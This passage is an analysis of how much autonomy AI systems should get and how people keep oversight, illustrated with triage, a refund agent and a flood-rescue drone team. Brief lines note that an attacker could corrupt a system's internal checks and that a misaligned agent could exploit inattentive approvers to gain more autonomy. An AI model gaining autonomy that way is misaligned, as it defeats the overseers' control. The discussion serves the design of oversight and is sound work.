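Ghanem asks what people can provide that no independent machine could, rather than whether a person should take part in each decision. Different AI models, ordinary test programs and mathematical proofs can all check a system's work, so an independent check doesn't always require a person. The three functions that remain for people are authority over the specification, accountability and the power to halt the system.

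Suppose one operating table is free and two patients need it. Surgery would raise a 70-year-old's chance of survival from 10% to 60%, and a 20-year-old's from 50% to 90%. A rule that maximises lives saved favours the older patient, as does a rule that favours whoever is most likely to die without surgery. If the older patient would live another 15 years after surviving and the younger another 60, a rule that maximises years of life favours the younger. A program can calculate all of this perfectly, but the results don't show which rule belongs in its specification, the statement of what it should do.

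Ghanem therefore reserves this choice for whoever the system is for. In a hospital, the patients have at least as good a claim to that role as the managers. They can't debate the rule while they are bleeding, so the hospital or a public authority would have to consult people before a disaster. Research that Ghanem cites gives some evidence that specifications deserve this attention. Several AI agents wrote software to the same specification, and the faults they shared were concentrated where it was difficult or ambiguous.

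Ghanem's claim about accountability is more limited because it depends on current law, which makes a named person or organisation responsible for an AI system's risks. If a country changed that law, the claim would need a new argument. The claim is also compatible with letting the triage program act alone, as long as the person who answers for the program has enough information, skill, time and authority to do so.

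The power to halt the system has to come from outside it, since an attacker who has corrupted the system may also have corrupted its internal checks. A separate, very simple program could stop the ranking if, say, it put every patient from one district last. Ghanem accepts such an automatic stop, but wants a person to decide when it should trigger and to answer for that choice.

None of these functions requires a person to approve individual actions, so Ghanem's position is easier to combine with fast decisions than a rule that a medic must confirm every ranking. But it offers less protection to a patient whose case is unusual. Even if the specification is sensible and the program works as intended, so that nobody has a reason to halt it, the patient may still die because no person looked at them.

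### What evidence can settle

Much of the argument is about facts that a hospital could investigate before using the program.

| Question | A test | What the result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program rank patients more accurately than medics? | Both rank the same patients, but only the medics' ranking affects treatment | Which patients should come first |
| Does it shift harm onto one group? | Compare missed urgent cases for each group | Whether a lower total can justify more harm to that group |
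| Does the director understand it well enough to answer for it? | The director predicts where it will fail, and testers check | Whether someone who took reasonable care can deserve blame |
| Do patients object to it? | Ask people before a disaster, after showing them both error rates | Whether the program wrongs those who object |
| Can staff stop it in time? | Plant faults during drills | Whether a person has to make the decision to stop |

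The two sides disagree about whether a benefit can justify wronging a person. Someone who favours weighing can count disrespect or unfairness as a harm, which a large enough benefit will outweigh. Someone who regards such wrongs as off limits won't accept them in exchange for other people's gains. Better data about the program can't resolve this, because the disagreement could remain even if both sides agreed on every error rate.

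If medics caused 500 deaths per 1,000 patients and the program still caused 3, would someone who wants to forbid machine triage change their mind? Many people who believe in moral limits accept that a limit can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. They then have to decide how many lives are enough, and part of their disagreement with people who would allow machine triage becomes one about numbers. Someone who would still forbid it has to justify that decision to the 497 patients in every 1,000 whom the program would have saved.

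## How should an organisation set and revise the level of autonomy?

An organisation that objects on principle to machines ranking patients can forbid it without estimating the benefit or risk. It still has to decide how much autonomy to allow for actions that nobody wants to forbid, and other people must be able to check how it decided. If a drone drops a crate on someone, investigators will ask who permitted the drop, on what evidence, and when anyone last reviewed that evidence.

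### Turning the comparison into a procedure

The comparison of benefit with risk can become a procedure with seven steps:

1. List every action the system could take, including those that its tools allow but nobody intends.
2. For each action, write down what would happen if the system couldn't take it alone.
3. Estimate the benefit and the harm as ranges, and check whether the decision changes within them.
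4. Set limits on where, when, how often and for how long the system may act.
5. Test the system inside those limits and just beyond them.
6. Record what it does in use, and what it would have done when a person decided instead.
7. Widen, narrow or withdraw the permission on conditions agreed in advance.

Suppose an online shop runs a software agent that answers customers and issues refunds. When the staff list what the agent can do, they find that its login also lets it delete customer accounts, so they remove that permission.

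A clerk approves each refund, gets 2% of them wrong and costs €2 in wages per decision. In trials, the agent got between 1% and 6% wrong. For 1,000 refunds averaging €30, the clerk costs €2,000 in wages and €600 in errors, while the agent's errors cost between €300 and €1,800, so the agent costs less even at its highest error rate. For 1,000 refunds averaging €2,000, the clerk costs €42,000 in wages and errors, and the agent costs between €20,000 and €120,000. For these larger refunds, the shop needs either a better estimate of the agent's error rate or a clerk's approval.

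A limit of €50 per refund wouldn't be enough by itself, because customers might discover wording that always gets them a refund. A daily limit of €3,000 on total refunds would restrict how much could be lost overnight.

The shop could double the limit once a clerk has checked 1,000 refunds and found fewer than ten errors, and go back to requiring approval after any day with ten errors. It should agree on these conditions before it starts, because a manager who has already cut the clerk's hours will be reluctant to restore them. Withdrawing the permission does little harm in a shop, where a clerk can take over the next morning. In a flood there may be nobody to take over, so a rescue service should also decide beforehand which limit it would tighten first.

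### As low as reasonably practicable

Official guidance supports this comparison but gives limited help in making it. The University of York's *4.2.1. Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation* (RAS means robotics and autonomous systems) says that whoever approves a system should justify the trade-off between its risks and benefits and account for the uncertainty in both. It notes that autonomy can remove risks, for example by keeping an operator away from a hazard, but its entry for practical guidance is only "To be determined".

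The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's companion page, *4.2 Risk acceptance*, adds that the approving bodies must accept any remaining risk. Some regulators have clear criteria for doing so, but where there are none, the organisation may have to construct its own justification.

The best-known criterion comes from British safety law, which requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the rule to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer would not have to spend £1 million to spare five people bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

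Inspectors usually decide by comparing an employer's precautions with established good practice. If a technology is too new to have any, they apply whatever existing practice fits and then weigh further measures from first principles. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an employer weighs a measure by dividing its cost by its benefit, and may reject it if the result is above a "disproportion factor", which is greater than 1 and rises with the seriousness of the risk.

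Suppose a radio relay would let a pilot keep control of a drone that now flies alone behind a ridge. The relay costs €40,000 a year and would prevent €15,000 of harm, so its cost is about 2.7 times its benefit. The agency has to buy it if the factor is 3, but not if it is 2.

When the safety measure is human approval, the agency should count deaths caused by delay on the safety side of the comparison, because the factor exists to favour safety over money and trouble. Suppose approval would prevent one death a year from wrong actions, but the delay would cause two. If the agency treated the delay as a cost and applied a factor of 3, it would have to require approval even though more people would die.

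*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison for a machine-learning model that examines X-ray pictures of welds. An inspector can examine every picture for £350 each, the model can decide alone, or, in a hybrid, the inspector can examine only the pictures in which the model reports one of the two most serious defects. The hybrid is cheaper, but the inspector never sees a crack that the model misses. In a test on 246 pictures, the model classed 2 of 64 cracked welds as undamaged.

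On their figures, the hybrid saves about £306 on each undamaged weld and loses about £2,090 on each cracked one. If cracks are the only defect, the hybrid has the lower expected cost when more than 87.2% of welds are undamaged. The ALARP rule is stricter, and with a disproportion factor of 3 the owner would have to keep inspecting everything until about 95.4% of welds were undamaged. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that inspectors never make mistakes, which they admit is unrealistic. Fallible inspectors would lower both thresholds.

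This calculation was possible because the welds fell into four categories and the researchers had test pictures of each. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that the likelihood of failure may be hard to state for systems that use machine learning. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that ALARP can be too strict for new technology, by requiring further reductions in a risk that people already accept, and too lax, by leaving a serious risk in place because no practicable remedy exists. An organisation can avoid leaving such a risk in place by setting a maximum that it won't exceed even after trying every practicable remedy. It must separately judge whether the system does enough good to be worth running, because ALARP concerns only the precautions.

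### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a search drone, the main claim might be that it can search a valley while out of contact without endangering anyone. Its makers would support this with narrower claims, for example that it stays below crewed aircraft and detects when it has left its operating conditions. They might offer 500 flights without a collision as evidence, but they would also have to argue that those flights resembled the real task. If all 500 were over open fields, they would be weak evidence that the drone can avoid power lines.

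Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and that AI developers have borrowed the name without most of the method. Developers tend to write the case after finishing a model, and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe mainly because engineers reduced its dangers at every stage of design, and tests are only one part of the argument. Engineers also keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system.

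An agency that buys a finished drone can't redo its design, but it can ask the maker which hazards it considered and what it changed as a result. The agency can also use guidance written for autonomous systems, such as York's SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as the first detailed method for building a safety case for an autonomous system. The foundation funded the programme that produced SACE, so its description isn't independent.

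The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This defends the method well, but doesn't protect against a badly executed case. An agency could pay someone outside the project to look for the weakest claim, and make approval depend on what that person finds.

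### Who can reasonably object?

A safety case can succeed even if one group gets all the benefit and another bears all the remaining risk. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the method to cover how benefit and risk are distributed. They consider a use ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject it.

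The organisation fills in three tables, which list the benefits to each group, the remaining risks, and the ways the system limits people's control over their own lives. It then looks for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear risk without benefit, and a group that gets only a minimal benefit should receive compensation. Finally, representatives of the affected groups discuss the tables with specialists and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result. Porter and colleagues recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion from serving only the most powerful participants.

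For a rescue drone, the tables might show that people living near the launch site put up with noise, filming and a small risk of a crash, while only people downstream need rescuing. The agency could change the drone's flight path, delete recordings of homes after a day, or promise to rescue the residents near the launch site too if their area floods.

The method requires evidence of how likely and how important each benefit and harm is for each group. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of these, including loss of privacy and constraints on personal freedom. Their only example is an imaginary robot taxi service. It is also unclear how many people to include, since even those who mined the metals for the battery bear some of the risk. The tables are still useful without exact measurements, because an empty row in the benefits table is easy to see.

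### A certificate for the level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would cover only a particular set of models, tools and surroundings. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate, though minor changes could go through a faster review.

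A certificate could help a company that combines agents from several suppliers, because the company would know which ones stop to ask. But it would be a poor substitute for a safety case, because a lower level of autonomy doesn't always make an agent safer. For example, an agent that moves money only after a user clicks "approve" may be as dangerous as one that moves it alone, if the user always clicks. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem, and add that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy.

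Their definition of a user includes other AI agents, which creates another gap. An agent could hold a certificate for the approver level even though another program gave every approval. A certificate meant to show human control should state that the approver must be a person.

Renewal could also be a burden. If a developer replaces its model every 30 days and each review takes 10 days, the developer must either delay each release or run an uncertified version for a third of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies, non-profit organisations or companies could act as certifiers. A company that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to approve quickly.

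### Changing the level during operation

The procedure so far sets a level and revises it between uses. Under variable autonomy, the level also changes during a mission, so designers need to decide what will raise or lower it and who may make the change.

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers and sorts the triggers for changing a machine's level of autonomy by whether they concern the task, the operator, the system or the environment. A drone might ask for approval when its task changes from searching to dropping a kit, and take over steering when its pilot stops responding. It might hand back control when its position sensor is failing or the wind is rising. Some researchers use eye trackers and wristbands to detect an overloaded operator, but these devices collect personal data and can misread it. A simpler method is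 to check whether the pilot has failed to answer two prompts.

If a storm cuts a drone's radio link to its pilot, there is more reason to let the drone act on its own, but the storm may also have obscured its camera. The drone should therefore get more autonomy only if the pilot can't decide and the drone's own checks show that it can still do the task.

Beyerer and colleagues (2021), in *Competent in use*, make such checks central to their design. Their paper, from a working group of Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's platform for artificial intelligence, covers robots in space, in the deep sea and in disaster areas. The robot continually compares the task with its skills, its condition, its available actions and the rules it must follow. If it isn't competent enough, it passes the task to a person, who may take over by remote control. The design also checks for ethical and legal problems,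 and keeps the person informed enough to take over at short notice.

Beyerer and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't assess themselves this comprehensively, and that doing so would first require combining several areas of AI research. Their guiding idea is to use as much autonomy as possible, with people intervening only where necessary. This seems too permissive as a starting point, since it grants autonomy even where a person could do the task equally well and in time. Handing over to a person also fails when no person can be reached, which is the situation that most often calls for autonomy.

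For that situation the drone needs a fallback, a simple action that is acceptable even when little else works. Returning to base is often suitable, but not if the route now crosses a helicopter landing site. Landing is safe in a field, but the drone would be lost if it came down in a river. The fallback also mustn't depend on whatever has failed, so a drone that has lost its satellite position can't use it to fly home. The team should practise the fallback by cutting the link on purpose.

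Changing the level of autonomy can confuse people. Suppose the picture returns after ten minutes and the pilot pushes the stick left to look at a roof, while the drone, still steering itself, turns right to avoid a wire. The pilot may push harder and fly into the wire when the drone hands over control. To prevent this, the drone could hover and report its position, charge and next planned move, then hand over control only when the pilot accepts.

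Frequent changes in the level of autonomy make confusion more likely. If a drone's link fails for five seconds in every twenty, and the level changes each time the link drops or returns, control changes hands six times a minute. Requiring a minute without contact before the drone takes over, and 30 seconds of steady contact before it hands control back, would prevent all of these transfers.

Designers can also fix the level for each part of a mission before it starts. Operators then know what to expect, but the system can't adapt to surprises. Reinmund and colleagues suggest a compromise in which designers assign some behaviour in advance and leave the rest adjustable. For a rescue service, it makes sense to set a maximum level for each action and let the operator or the drone choose any level up to that maximum.

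The evidence for any of these designs is thin. Only four of the 42 papers reported field tests, though 13 concerned search and rescue. Half of the 28 experiments took place in virtual environments, and at least 11 used university students as operators. The studies tested operators rather than bystanders, so they can't show how someone on a roof would react to a drone that suddenly changes course.

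### A flood-response drone team

Suppose a river has flooded a town. A rescue service has six drones, four boats and a command post, and its radio coverage has gaps. Its software could search for people, drop supplies, redirect boats and order an evacuation. The figures below are invented to show how the procedure can lead to a different level of autonomy for each action.

The baseline for searching is a crewed helicopter that won't arrive for three hours. A wrong turn wastes only a few minutes, so the drones may choose their own routes inside a marked area, below the height at which helicopters fly. Each drone may search for 20 minutes while out of contact. A longer limit would let it cover more ground, but people it had found would wait longer to be reported. If it sees someone in the water, it drops a float if it has one, then returns to radio range at once to report them.

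Supplies need two separate rules. Suppose someone in cold water with nothing to hold has a 20% chance of drowning before a boat arrives, and a float would halve that risk. The drones never struck a dummy in 300 practice drops, so the true strike rate is probably below 1%. If one strike in ten were fatal, dropping a float would probably add less than 0.1 percentage points to the person's risk of death, while the float would remove 10. Even if strikes were ten times as common in real conditions, dropping the float would be much safer than waiting.

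If food would lower the risk of death for someone on a dry roof by only 0.05 percentage points over the next two hours, a drop could do more harm than good. In that case, the drone should keep the food until a pilot has looked at the roof and approved the drop.

Redirecting a boat helps one household and makes another wait, and the coordinator may have information the software lacks, such as a passenger's need for insulin. The software therefore proposes each redirection, and the coordinator must approve it. If the coordinator doesn't answer within two minutes, the proposal goes to the boat's skipper, who is also a person and can see the water. An empty boat with no assignment is easier to recall, so the software may send it unless the coordinator objects within a minute.

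The mayor can be reached by phone, so the software may recommend an area to evacuate and draft the message, but it may not issue the order. The exception is a dam failure. The mayor signs an evacuation order for this in advance, and it takes effect if two separate gauges upstream both show a sudden rise. Relying on one gauge would repeat Boeing's mistake with MCAS, which acted on readings from a single sensor.

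| Action | Level while the link works | Time limit | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Drone chooses its route; pilot can stop it | Until the battery reserve | Searches the marked area for 20 minutes, then returns to radio range |
| Dropping a float to someone in the water | Drone drops it unless the pilot objects | 20 seconds to object | Drops one float per person without waiting |
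| Dropping food or medicine | Pilot must approve | No answer means no drop | Keeps the load |
| Redirecting a boat in use | Coordinator must approve | Two minutes, then the skipper decides | Crew finishes its current task and the skipper chooses the next |
| Sending an empty boat | Software sends it unless the coordinator objects | One minute to object | Skipper chooses |
| Ordering an evacuation | Software recommends; mayor decides | Five minutes, then the deputy decides | Deputy decides by radio; the signed order applies only to a dam failure |

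Before the flood season, the team should test these rules with the link cut, in wind and near wires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* advises considering how people change their behaviour in response to an autonomous system. A stranded resident might wade towards a drone, thinking it has come to collect them, so the tests should include volunteers playing residents, and each drone should have a loudspeaker.

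During the flood, each drone should record its sensor readings, its actions, its level of autonomy and what made that level change. Reinmund and colleagues describe a similar recorder, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, for investigating accidents involving robots. Afterwards, the team can compare the software's proposals for the boats with the coordinator's decisions, and find out what happened to the people whom each plan would have reached first.

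If those comparisons favour the software over several floods, the team might extend the one-minute rule to boats in use. If a float hits someone or two drones nearly collide, the team should require human approval for that action again until it understands the cause. It should also put new software through the drills again before giving it any of the previous version's permissions.

### What the law allows

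The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. The software that redirects boats would almost certainly count as high-risk. A drone that only films the water for a pilot probably wouldn't, but one that ranks the people it finds for rescue probably would.

Under the Act, high-risk systems must allow effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight must suit the risk, the level of autonomy and the setting. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so the one-minute rule for empty boats could comply if the coordinator really has time to look.

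These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has deferred the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as dispatch and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until the duties apply, the rescue service has to hold its supplier to these standards by contract.

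The Act also makes an exception for emergencies. For exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, a national authority may allow a high-risk system into use for a limited period before its conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, is complete. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, a civil protection authority may start using the system and request permission during or soon after its use. If the national authority refuses, the civil protection authority must immediately stop using the system and discard its results.

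This derogation postpones paperwork more than it expands autonomy, because the authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including human oversight. Discarding the results also can't undo an action already taken, such as sending a boat to the wrong street.

American weapons policy makes a different kind of exception. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. It exempts certain weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must still supervise these weapons, which may select objects such as missiles as targets, but not people. A revision in January 2023 extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles.

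The exemption depends on features that an outsider could check, including what the weapon targets and what it protects. The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review for "urgent military need", which is much easier to interpret broadly. Congress now requires notice of such waivers. The directive also requires a weapon to be tested again after machine learning changes how it operates. That would be a good rule for unarmed rescue drones too, though the directive doesn't cover them.

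Aviation law determines whether the drones may fly. The EU's common aviation rules exempt search and rescue, firefighting and similar work that a public authority carries out or commissions in the public interest, so national rules usually apply. Volunteers with their own drones don't get this exemption automatically. In the EU's lightly regulated "open" category, they must normally keep the drone in sight and below 120 metres, must be able to intervene in its flight, and may not drop anything from it. Flights outside these limits generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment.

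In the United States, the FAA's general rule for small drones, Part 107, requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and be able to direct it. The rule allows drops that don't create an undue hazard. Emergency responders can request fast approval for flights that the rule would otherwise forbid, and government agencies can operate under a separate FAA authorisation for public aircraft. A plan to search for 20 minutes without a link goes well beyond an ordinary flight under either system. The rescue service should therefore ask for permission in the dry season, so that it still has time to buy a relay if the FAA refuses.
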